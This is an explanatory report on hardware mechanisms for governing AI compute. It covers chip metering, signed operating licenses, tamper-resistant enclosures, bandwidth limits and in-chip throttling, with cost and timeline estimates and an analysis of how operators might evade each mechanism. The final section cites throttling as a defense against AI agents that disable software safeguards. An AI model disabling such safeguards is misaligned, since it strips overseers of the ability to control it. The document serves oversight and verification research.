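Monitoring software has been able to get a standard set of readings from Nvidia's chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists these readings, which include how busy the chip's matrix circuits (tensor cores) are, broken down by number format.

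Someone then has to convert counts of instructions into FLOP. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of energy use in small AI devices, uses this formula for ordinary instructions:

F = 2 × F_fma + F_mul + F_add

F_mul and F_add are the numbers of multiplications and additions. F_fma is the number of fused instructions, which count twice because each one multiplies and adds in one step. One instruction to the matrix circuits performs far more operations, so the number of these instructions is multiplied by a factor that depends on the chip. *Pagoda* uses 2,048 for Nvidia's Ampere generation. If a regulator doubled this factor by mistake, every total for that chip would be almost double.

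A quicker method uses one counter and the clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes it as a way for operators to measure how well they use their chips. If the matrix circuits are active half the time and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, the chip is working at about 40 percent of its peak. The method covers every job in a fleet without software changes.

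Counts like these seem accurate if nobody interferes with them. In a small experiment, *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that a standard formula for training compute matched the total that an Nvidia profiling tool measured. A willing operator could therefore meter its own chips today.

An operator could also tamper with the counts today. The chip generates them, but software on the server collects and adds them up, and Monfared and colleagues write that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them. No current commercial GPU has a trustworthy way to record its own use.

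To fix this, the chip would have to keep the total in protected memory, where it could only go up and would survive a restart, and sign each total the way it signs an attestation report. Ansari considers reused counters the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a determined cheater.

An outside power meter could provide a rough check on the work a chip reports. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely might require a device inside the server for each of thousands of chips. Power readings would expose a chip that reported no work while drawing full power, but they might miss a counter that underreported the work by a third, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much.

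Intel already sells server processors that record how much customers use optional features. *Add meter certificate support* (Box, 2022) describes Linux software that reads this record, called a "meter certificate". The metering supports a plan in which customers pay for what they use, according to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*. A manufacturer can therefore ship a meter as an ordinary product, but a state hiding a training run would be a much stronger opponent than a customer avoiding a bill.

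### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor that Ammann and Dalrymple want to place beside the AI chip comes from a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor.

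If sensors such as a mesh of fine wires in the walls detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases the signing key and can disable the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests several ways to count a chip's computation: using the chip's own performance counters, using the programs sent to the chip, or estimating the count from its power use. A guarantee processor may therefore rely on the same counters as the cheaper design. The enclosure stops the owner from altering a reading on its way to the guarantee processor, but the total will still be wrong if the AI chip reports a false number.

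Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random part of the chip's calculations. They would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 identical processing units on a Blackwell chip, which is about half a percent of the whole chip. That would be enough to spot-check results but not to redo all the work.

The guarantee processor stores the count in its own memory, which should hold months of records. It then signs a certificate that the owner can show to a verifier. The certificate can be as vague as "less than X total FLOP", so the owner need not reveal exactly how much compute it used.

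An owner could try to break into the enclosure, exploit a flaw in the guarantee processor's software or use chips that never had one. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because an attack that takes a specialist laboratory a week per chip is of little use to someone with 10,000 chips. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and a crew may need to open it for repairs.

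Checking all of a chip's traffic could also slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, or an equivalent amount of dedicated circuitry. Encrypting only the traffic on the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Ansari calls the overall effect on performance an open engineering question.

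### How ready the two designs are

Counter-based metering works now if the operator cooperates. According to Ansari, metering that can withstand an uncooperative operator still requires R&D. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of them into data centers would take another 4 years.

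The flexHEG design is at an earlier stage. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the idea was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security.

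Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which seems optimistic given their own estimates. They estimate that deployment would take 2 to 4 years if engineers can easily add the system to existing hardware. If chip designers have to build it in, Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. If designers started in October 2026, that replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

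Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, but the parties to international agreements, who have the most reason to distrust each other, would wait longest for a meter they could trust.

### Which operations to count

AI chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers. *Democratizing AI* gives a Hopper chip's advertised peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while Petrie and Aarne give 1,980 trillion for an H100 using 8-bit integers. A meter that counted only floating-point operations (FLOP) would miss integer operations.

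A regulator could count every operation equally, but then a chip would use up its budget twice as fast in the 8-bit format, even though each operation is less precise. If each 8-bit operation counted as half, an hour at full speed would use the same amount of the budget in either format. But a developer who learned to train well with 8-bit numbers would then get twice as many operations from the same budget. Neither rule is clearly right, and both require the meter to record each format separately. The matrix-circuit readings that Wassermann and colleagues list include integer work but have no separate entry for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the H100 also supports.

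Another problem is that a meter counts wasted work, including crashed runs, abandoned experiments, and the recomputation that the EU's rules let developers leave out of their declared totals. Baker and colleagues note that during inference, a chip normally performs only the operations the model requires.

Waste matters less under a cap because operators have their own reasons to avoid it. Idle time is a bigger concern, at least if the meter counts clock cycles, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest as one measure of activity, because the clock keeps running while the chip waits for data from memory. Chips often wait during inference, so a chatbot would use up more of a clock-cycle budget per useful operation than a training run would.

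### Adding counts from thousands of chips

A regulator can calculate a data center's total computation by adding up the readings from all of its chips. The total for one model is harder to find because it requires knowing which chips contributed to that model. A company could divide one large run into several that it claims are unrelated.

Petrie and Aarne propose that whenever a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attach a record of all the computation that could have influenced them. This record can't be a single running total, because results go back and forth between chips and the same work would be counted repeatedly. In their example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

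| Step | Single running total | Separate entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 FLOP | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

With a single total, A adds the 3,000 it receives to the 2,000 it already had. With separate entries, A keeps the higher of the two values for each chip:

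F_s = max(F_s, F_s′)

Here F_s is the recorded count for chip s, and F_s′ is the count that has just arrived. The entries sum to 3,000, which is correct. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in a large training run.

Before a job starts, the operator restarts each chip to erase its memory, and the chip's count of computation starts from zero. Resetting the count is safe when measuring the computation behind one model, because nothing from the earlier job remains on the chip. A monthly cap would need a second count that continues through restarts.

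The log can also omit work. If a chip generates reasoning text for training but all of its attempts fail, the chip may never send anything, so no other chip would record its work. Those discarded attempts would count under the European Commission's guidelines.

A more serious loophole is to save a half-trained model outside the metered system and bring it back as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, an auditor could inspect samples of incoming data and approve the data's hash, or the system could delay the data's entry. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months if the system stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and delayed outside data by three months.

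A chatbot service cannot delay customers' questions by three months, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without requiring an explanation, and log the running total so that data cannot build up unnoticed.

### A month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The chips perform about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in total, just above the EU's threshold.

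The meters would show 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP for several different uses of the month. The company could have spent it on one large training run, or on 5,000 experiments that each used an eight-chip server for seven and a half days. It could also have used the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier examples to process about 51 trillion tokens from customers, research agents or both, if inference reached the same 40 percent.

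An inspector who only counted the chips could work out that they performed at most 2.6 × 10^25 16-bit operations, the total at full speed. The meters give the actual figure, about 40 percent of that maximum. This helps in enforcing a precise budget, but a regulator who wanted only a rough limit could get much of the benefit from counting chips.

### What a compute budget would do to automated research

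The main advantage of a compute budget over classifying workloads is that it covers research agents without anyone having to identify them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps that would stop a chip once it had performed a set amount of computation. The proposal mainly targets large training runs, but a cap on all of a company's computation would also cover its agents and experiments.

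The company would still decide what to cut. Suppose it uses 10^25 FLOP a month, 40 percent for research and 60 percent for customers, and a regulator halves its budget. It could keep all of its research and cut its service to customers by five-sixths. Few companies could afford to lose that much revenue for long. But a company that expected automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals might accept the loss for several months, just when a regulator would most want research to slow down. The regulator would also have to keep shrinking the budget as algorithms improved to maintain the same effect.

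The flexHEG log could in principle improve on a simple total by tracking the earlier computation that contributed to each result. If an agent reads the scores from 5,000 experiments and uses them to design the next one, the records of all 5,000 pass through the agent's chip into the new experiment's log. A limit on the computation behind any one model would then cover the whole series of experiments.

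However, if the agent's chip also serves customers, their requests go into the same log, and the count again mixes research with service. The company could also send the scores through an ordinary computer outside the metered system. A score is only a few bytes long, so thousands could fit within even a small allowance for unexplained data.

Petrie and Aarne hope that guarantee processors will eventually run more sophisticated checks, such as whether a chip is training a model or whether a developer ran a safety evaluation properly. These checks would combine metering with classification, but Petrie and Aarne list none for automated research.

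## Licenses that chips must renew to keep running

Offline licensing can stop a chip, whereas a meter only records how much the chip has computed. The chip runs only while it holds a valid signed license, and when the license runs out, the chip halts until its owner obtains another. The owner can transfer requests and licenses by any means, so the chip needs no constant network connection.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that halt unless their licenses are renewed, because an owner could block a regulator's shutdown command by unplugging a cable. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing among the tools for a global "Compute Pause Button".

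### From request to expiry

In Petrie's 2025 design, a license goes through five steps.

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero and it cannot do useful work.
2. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, that it will use only once. The owner forwards the nonce to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a license for that nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer built in. If the license is genuine and matches the nonce, the chip adds the amount granted to its allowance.
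5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until the owner supplies a license for a new nonce.

A valid license adds the number of units it specifies to the chip's allowance, and each operation subtracts one. The chip works only while its allowance is above zero.

The nonce prevents an owner from using one license twice. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces and calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, a new nonce has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching an old one.

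A license can allow a set number of operations or clock cycles, and clock cycles roughly measure time. Longer licenses need fewer renewals, but a refusal to renew then takes longer to have any effect.

### A version for existing chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest design that might work as a firmware update. The design normally doesn't use nonces. Each license is a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a number of clock cycles and a license number. The chip accepts the file if the identity matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, and the signature is genuine. It then records the license number and starts counting down the clock cycles.

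The example license in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the license lasts just under seven days. A regulator can issue several licenses in advance, and the chip can store them so that work continues without a pause.

The design requires the chip to verify its firmware, because otherwise an owner could install a version with the licensing code removed. The chip must also record used licenses in memory that survives a shutdown and that the owner cannot rewrite. If a chip lacks such memory, Petrie proposes that it request a fresh license with a nonce every time it starts.

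The remaining feature is rollback protection, which stops the chip from accepting old firmware. Without it, an owner could reinstall last year's version, which contains no licensing code, and it would pass the signature check because the manufacturer's signature is still valid. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up and rejects any firmware whose version number is lower than the counter. Someone has to raise the counter when new firmware is installed, so Petrie wants the chip's attestation report to include the counter's value.

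The counter does not protect against flaws in approved firmware. If version 12 has a flaw and the chip's counter is at 12, the owner can keep using version 12 even after the manufacturer releases a corrected version 13.

Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has all three features. It is less clear how much secure memory the chip has to spare. The safest place to record used licenses is in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, and there may be only tens or hundreds of unused ones. A chip with 100 spare fuses that burned one per license could accept a license every 18 days for five years. But the chip loses the rest of its license whenever it powers off, so one that shut down every week would run out of fuses in less than two years.

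Petrie estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the firmware could reach new chips and chips already sold within a year, though getting owners to install it is a separate problem. Petrie thinks the task is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

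These estimates date from 2024 and rely on public documents. Two years later, Ansari cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. The one-year figure is plausible for firmware that works on a cooperative owner's chips, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the firmware would resist an owner trying to defeat it.

### Thousands of locks in the silicon

An attacker with physical access could target firmware licensing at a few critical points, perhaps by tampering with the wires that carry the meter's signal or disabling the part that halts the chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads licensing over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licenses and keeps its own allowance.

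Each block also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as directing data packets left or right by address. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that task and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a gate takes about four transistors, which comes to 36,000. The random-number generator and the remaining logic add little, so Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block. The share of an H100's 80 billion transistors that 10,000 blocks would use is:

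(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

The blocks would also take up roughly this share of the chip's area, if their transistors take up as much room as the average transistor. The estimate excludes the extra design work, and Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks among the chip's other circuits could complicate the layout.

Having many blocks helps most against attacks that must succeed on each block separately. Suppose an attacker can bypass a block without damage 99.9 percent of the time and has to bypass all 10,000. The chance of unlocking the whole chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who could tolerate a few broken blocks would do better, so the blocks have to control circuits that the chip needs.

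The usual tool for editing a chip's circuits is a focused ion beam. Petrie argues that the features on leading AI chips are too small for most such tools, and that placing the security circuits right beside the circuits they control would make each edit riskier. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret, non-state $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Withstanding a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

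Having many copies of a block does not help if they all contain the same mistake. An attacker who found a sequence of inputs that raised the allowance without a license could use it on all 10,000 blocks at once. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptography.

One kind of license uses no cryptography. The authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must supply the 50 bits that the nonce selects. An attacker who saved every license for five years, at roughly one a month, would know at most half of the secret and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take about a year.

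Petrie suggests guarding against sabotage during design or manufacture with a design audit and the same kind of random sampling that Baker and colleagues propose for verification devices. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing defenses and finds that none is sufficient by itself, so these checks would need to be combined with others.

Licensing each block separately also makes renewal more work. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each, or 160 kilobytes. Petrie gives a figure of about 10 kilobytes, which would cover fewer than 1,000 blocks. For a cluster of 10,000 such chips, the authority would have to sign 100 million licenses at every renewal, or about 1,200 a second if renewals were daily. A data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security might also object to sending out so many random-looking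 numbers, which could conceal stolen data.

### A single hardened module

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a design between these two. Every high-performance data-center AI chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating license, the chip had a current one.

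Rollback protection still lets owners stay on an approved firmware version with a known flaw. Requiring up-to-date firmware would prevent this. Apple already uses a similar module, the Secure Enclave, in its phones and laptops. It allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which also helps deter theft (CNAS, December 2024). An AI chip's module would be harder to secure because the chip's owner might try to break it.

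| | Firmware license | CNAS security module | Embedded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | Firmware on the chip | One hardened module per chip | Thousands of circuits across the chip |
| Earliest availability | Within a year, in the best case | 18 months to 4 years of development | A future generation of chips, probably years away |
| Chips covered | New chips and possibly those already sold | New chips | New chips |
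| Work for a physical attacker | A few critical points per chip | One better-protected module per chip | Thousands of separate circuits per chip |
| Flaw that could defeat it widely | A bug in a firmware version the chip still accepts | A bug in the module | A bug common to every type of block |

Firmware is the fastest option, and embedded blocks should be the hardest to tamper with, though nobody has published an attack test on either. A regulator could use more than one option. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licenses on some exported chips, then making the hardware tamper-evident, and later working toward hardware that resists tampering without inspections. Petrie's firmware paper also treats firmware as a first stage and proposes that later hardware accept licenses in the same format, so the authority could keep its approval process.

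### What a license can depend on

A license in either of Petrie's designs contains very little information. Before signing it, the authority checks who owns the chip, where the chip is and what it is computing. The chip enforces the authority's decision without checking those things itself.

The simplest condition for a license is that the chip and its owner appear on a register kept by the regulator. Petrie suggests that an application could also state the chip's location and purpose. If a surprise inspection finds chips missing, the regulator stops issuing licenses for them. A smuggler would then have to file repeated false applications to keep the chips running.

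The authority could require evidence of location from the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

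The authority could also make renewal depend on a workload check, for example by refusing to sign the coming week's license until the operator produces a complete attestation log for the past week or passes a recomputation of sampled work. CNAS suggests using licenses to penalize owners who refuse legally required verification. Penalizing refusal is easier to justify than halting a chip whenever a classifier raises an alarm. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, automatically denying licenses after alarms would shut down about three compliant chips for every noncompliant one.

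Petrie mentions licenses that permit only certain model weights or approved workloads as a subject for future research. This would be a big change, because a block that directs packets has no information about which model the chip is running. Some other part of the chip would have to identify the model and report it reliably.

Like a compute budget, a license can halt research agents without anyone identifying them, because an unlicensed chip can't run anything. Halting only the agents would still require finding them, and a company could move them to chips licensed to serve customers. Licensing chips to run only particular model weights would not prevent this if the agents and customers used the same model.

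In the firmware design, an owner could also save up licenses for chips that are switched off and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes requiring attested proof that a chip has used its old licenses before it receives more. Nonces make saving harder because a license works only for a number the chip has already generated. In the 2025 design, a chip also loses its whole allowance when it loses power.

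### When a license does not arrive

If chips halt by default when their licenses aren't renewed, a broken network link, a software fault at the authority or a clerical mistake could also halt the chips of lawful users, such as hospitals.

Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection after a network failure. Operators could also send nonces and receive licenses by satellite, or carry both on a storage device.

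These measures help less after a power cut. In the 2025 design, every block restarts with an allowance of zero, so a data center that briefly lost power would need new licenses for all its chips before it could resume work, even if they had held six days' allowance a moment earlier. If the network also went down, the data center couldn't use its working chips. The firmware design reduces this problem because the chip can load a stored license when it restarts. However, stored licenses that keep a data center running during an outage would also keep it running after an authority deliberately refused to issue new ones.

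The blocks could fail too. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a failed one. Chip designers already deal with faults in other repeated circuits, and Petrie expects the same techniques to work here. But making a block easy to switch off when it fails also makes it easier for an attacker to switch off.

The worst accident would be losing the authority's private keys. Nobody could then sign new licenses, and the chips would become permanently useless as their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each extra copy gives a thief another target.

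### Stolen keys and signatures from several parties

Someone who steals the authority's private key can sign unlimited licenses that every chip will accept. The theft might go unnoticed, although an owner who kept drawing full power without requesting licenses would look suspicious.

Recovering from a stolen key would be difficult in both designs. The embedded blocks have the public key wired into the silicon, so the authority could not replace it on finished chips. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch to limit the damage. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. In the firmware design, an update could replace the key, but an owner with forged licenses would have no reason to install it. The firmware design also depends on the manufacturer's signing key, which a thief or a dishonest employee could use to approve firmware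 with no licensing code.

Both of Petrie's papers propose requiring signatures from several parties. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that each signer has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable on a given day and a 5 percent chance of having its key stolen over the life of the chips, and that all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance of no valid license on a given day | Chance that thieves can forge licenses | Who can halt a chip by refusing |
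|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% | The only signer |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% | Any two signers |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% | Any one signer |

Requiring two of three signers improves on a single signer in every column. Requiring all three protects best against theft but makes outages more common. Assuming that signers fail independently is optimistic, because three signers that bought the same secure storage device could all lose their keys through one flaw.

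In an international system, the signers might be governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect the most distinctive benefits of guarantee processors to come in international governance, and the flexHEG designers have proposed operating licenses that need approval from all or most of a set of governments. A related idea, joint cryptographic approval of training runs, has no prototype, according to Ansari, and its proponents have not settled who should sign, how to manage the keys or what happens when a signer does not respond. Treating silence as refusal would let one missing signer cause a shutdown wherever the rules require unanimity, while treating it as consent would let anyone avoid a halt by obstructing the signers' communications.

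### A government that favors one company

Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government "slow R&D at all but a favored company". They are writing about tools for pacing AI research in general, but the warning applies closely to licenses for individual chips. An official could renew one company's licenses and find reasons to refuse everyone else's. Governments can already favor companies through contracts and export permits. Licensing would also let them halt a rival's existing machines within days, perhaps before a court could hear the case.

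The licensing authority doesn't have to be a government. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue the license keys. Petrie argues against letting the manufacturer issue them, because it might approve licenses too readily to avoid bad publicity. Under Petrie's proposal, the manufacturer would only deliver licenses that the regulator has signed.

Requiring several governments to sign each license prevents one of them from secretly licensing a favored company's chips during a halt that the others support. But if every signature is required, a government can still favor a company by refusing to sign for its rivals. Under a two-of-three rule, it would need a second government to refuse as well.

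Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so it would be impractical to exempt one company or a military from a shutdown. The scheme's purpose would be to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would support it only if milder rules, such as legal liability, proved insufficient.

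Licensing either every chip or none is the most direct way to guard against favoritism, but it gives up most of the conditions that make licenses useful. The authority could not stop a smuggler, or an owner who has failed a workload check, without shutting down everyone else's chips. Nor could it halt research clusters while leaving hospitals running. The signers might hesitate to use such a broad power until the evidence of danger was overwhelming.

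Shared signatures also need a different defense against reuse, since the chips no longer generate their own nonces. If each weekly signature carried a number and a chip accepted any number higher than its last, an owner could leave chips in storage for a year, collect the 52 published signatures, and then run the chips for 52 weeks during a pause. Preventing this would require a clock inside the chip that the owner could not turn back, even while the power was off. *d/acc* doesn't specify one. Signing rules also wouldn't affect any chips that a state made for itself without the lock.

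## Slowing chips and limiting their connections

A regulator can also restrain a cluster with measures milder than the full stop that follows an expired license. One is to limit how fast chips can send data to each other, which mainly affects jobs that need many chips at once. Another is to slow the work inside each chip.

### Full speed only within a small group

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous AI models, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from its export controls. Researchers at RAND took up the request in January 2024. One of their ideas is the "fixed set", which CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls bandwidth bottlenecking. It would leave a chip usable for most purposes but make it hard to combine with thousands of others.

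In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, chips would come in a preset group, or pod, and exchange data at high speed only with other chips in the same pod. Connections to anything outside the pod would be very slow. The chips would also test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they detected one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a pod of 128 chips whose outside connection can carry inference text but not training gradients. This limit makes a large training run impractical, so a verifier has less need to work out what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think the approach would take only minor changes to existing technology. It requires physical access to the data center but no access to the developer's code.

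Chips in large clusters break fairly often, and replacing one in a fixed pod is awkward because a mechanism that admits a replacement might also admit an extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to, and a regulator sets an adjustable cap on how many connections each chip may have. CNAS also favors limits that the exporter can update after the sale, so that the rules can keep up with new training methods. However, an attacker who forged an update could raise the cap.

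It is less clear which equipment should enforce the limit. Cluster-management software can map the whole layout, but the owner might tamper with the software. Chips and network switches can detect only the devices directly connected to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips encrypt everything they send, and that only chips in a permitted group receive the keys to decrypt it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt NVLink traffic, so part of the necessary hardware exists, but according to Ansari, no chip yet implements the restriction.

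### What slow cables do to a training run

A simpler option is to limit how fast data can move between racks, the cabinets that hold servers. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers racks with about 100 H100-class chips each, connected at about 400 gigabytes per second. Replacing the fast cables with ordinary ones could cut this to 100 megabytes per second. Devices on the cables could verify that traffic stays below a lower limit, such as 100 kilobytes per second.

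Suppose 100 such racks train the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, with 4 million tokens per batch. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 10,000 chips finish the arithmetic for one step in 0.6 seconds. The racks must then combine their gradients before the next step. Suppose this requires sending 10 GB over each rack's connection. This assumption is optimistic for the developer, because the full gradients would take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter.

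| Speed between racks | Time to send 10 GB | Slowdown with an exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | 0.025 seconds | 1.04 times | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100 MB per second | 100 seconds | 168 times | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 KB per second | 28 hours | 167,000 times | 1,700 times | 84 times |

The last two columns show why the exact limit matters. Researchers have developed training methods in which groups of chips work separately and merge their results only occasionally. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Clymer cites Google results in which groups exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often, with little loss of performance. If these results carry over to frontier models, a limit of 100 MB per second would barely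 slow a training run. A limit of 100 KB per second would still slow it severely, though better compression would reduce the effect.

Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore doubt that fixed sets will remain useful in the long term. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. The table is only a rough guide, since it assumes that chips sit idle during each exchange and that the developer changes nothing else.

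Connection limits could also be easier to defeat by tampering than other on-chip mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass gradients between pods. By contrast, an owner would have to unlock every chip to defeat a license.

### Why inference suffers less

Inference mostly sends text in and out of a rack, and text needs little bandwidth. A 2,000-token exchange is about 8 KB, which takes 0.08 seconds to pass through a 100 KB per second connection. Clymer estimates the total traffic from figures for Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That works out to about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 KB, per second for each rack of 100 chips. If only a third of the chips were serving requests, those racks would each need about 60 KB per second, still below the 100 KB limit.

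The limit would still cause some trouble for inference. Images and video could easily exceed it. Loading the 100-billion-parameter model onto a rack at 100 KB per second would take 23 days, so operators would need a separate fast channel for approved models, which would have to be guarded. The pod must also be large enough to hold the whole model, because chips in different pods would have to exchange intermediate results over the slow connection for every token.

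Reinforcement learning falls between the two. Each rack can generate rollouts by itself, but it regularly needs new weights from the chips that perform the updates. Clymer calculates that sending a 3 GB model at 100 KB per second would take about eight hours, whereas developers now update the model every few minutes. He thinks training could probably still work with this delay, which is one reason he also wants much stricter checks on inference.

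### Experiments that fit inside the limit

Connection limits would do least to slow the many small experiments that automated research depends on. If an experiment fits on one server, its gradients never cross the restricted cables. The agent sends code and receives a score, and even a megabyte of this traffic takes only ten seconds at 100 KB per second. The earlier example of 5,000 experiments in a month, each on its own eight-chip server, could go ahead almost unchanged.

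Training data is the main exception. A dataset of 100 billion tokens is about 400 GB and would take 46 days to send to a server at the same speed. A company could avoid the wait by copying its standard datasets to every server before the limit took effect, and experiments on model designs or training methods could then reuse them. Experiments that needed new data from elsewhere would be slower.

Clymer suggests developers might make rapid progress by training a GPT-3-sized model on every rack every few hours. This seems too optimistic, because repeating GPT-3's training would occupy 100 H100-class chips for about three months. But the same number of chips could run a 10^22 FLOP experiment in about three days, so 100 racks could complete roughly 1,000 of these experiments in a month. Research agents could also keep running at nearly full speed, because they work mainly with text, but the company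 would have trouble using their discoveries in a new frontier model until the limit was lifted.

### Throttling inside the chip

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July study from Princeton University, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing the chip itself, mainly as a defense against AI systems that misbehave. An AI agent with broad access to a computer might disable software safeguards, but it could not reach a control that exists only in the hardware. Throttling would also give operators a milder response to suspicious behavior than shutting the chip down.

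The controls act on the chip's memory. A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory and copies what it needs into the L2 cache, a smaller, faster memory that all its cores share. Each core also has a small "shared memory" for the data it is working on. Ma and Forzani tested ten possible controls in a simulator and chose four. The table shows how much performance falls when each control cuts a resource to one-eighth or makes the cache's delay eight times longer. Flip-flops are circuits that store one bit each.

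| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text | Added flip-flops | Time to settle (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use less of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Delay requests to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measured in this way |
| Limit how often the L2 cache responds | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Limit access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

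When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and reuses the same data. If the cache is too small to hold that data, the chip must keep fetching it from main memory. A longer delay on each fetch barely slows the chip, because it has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits.

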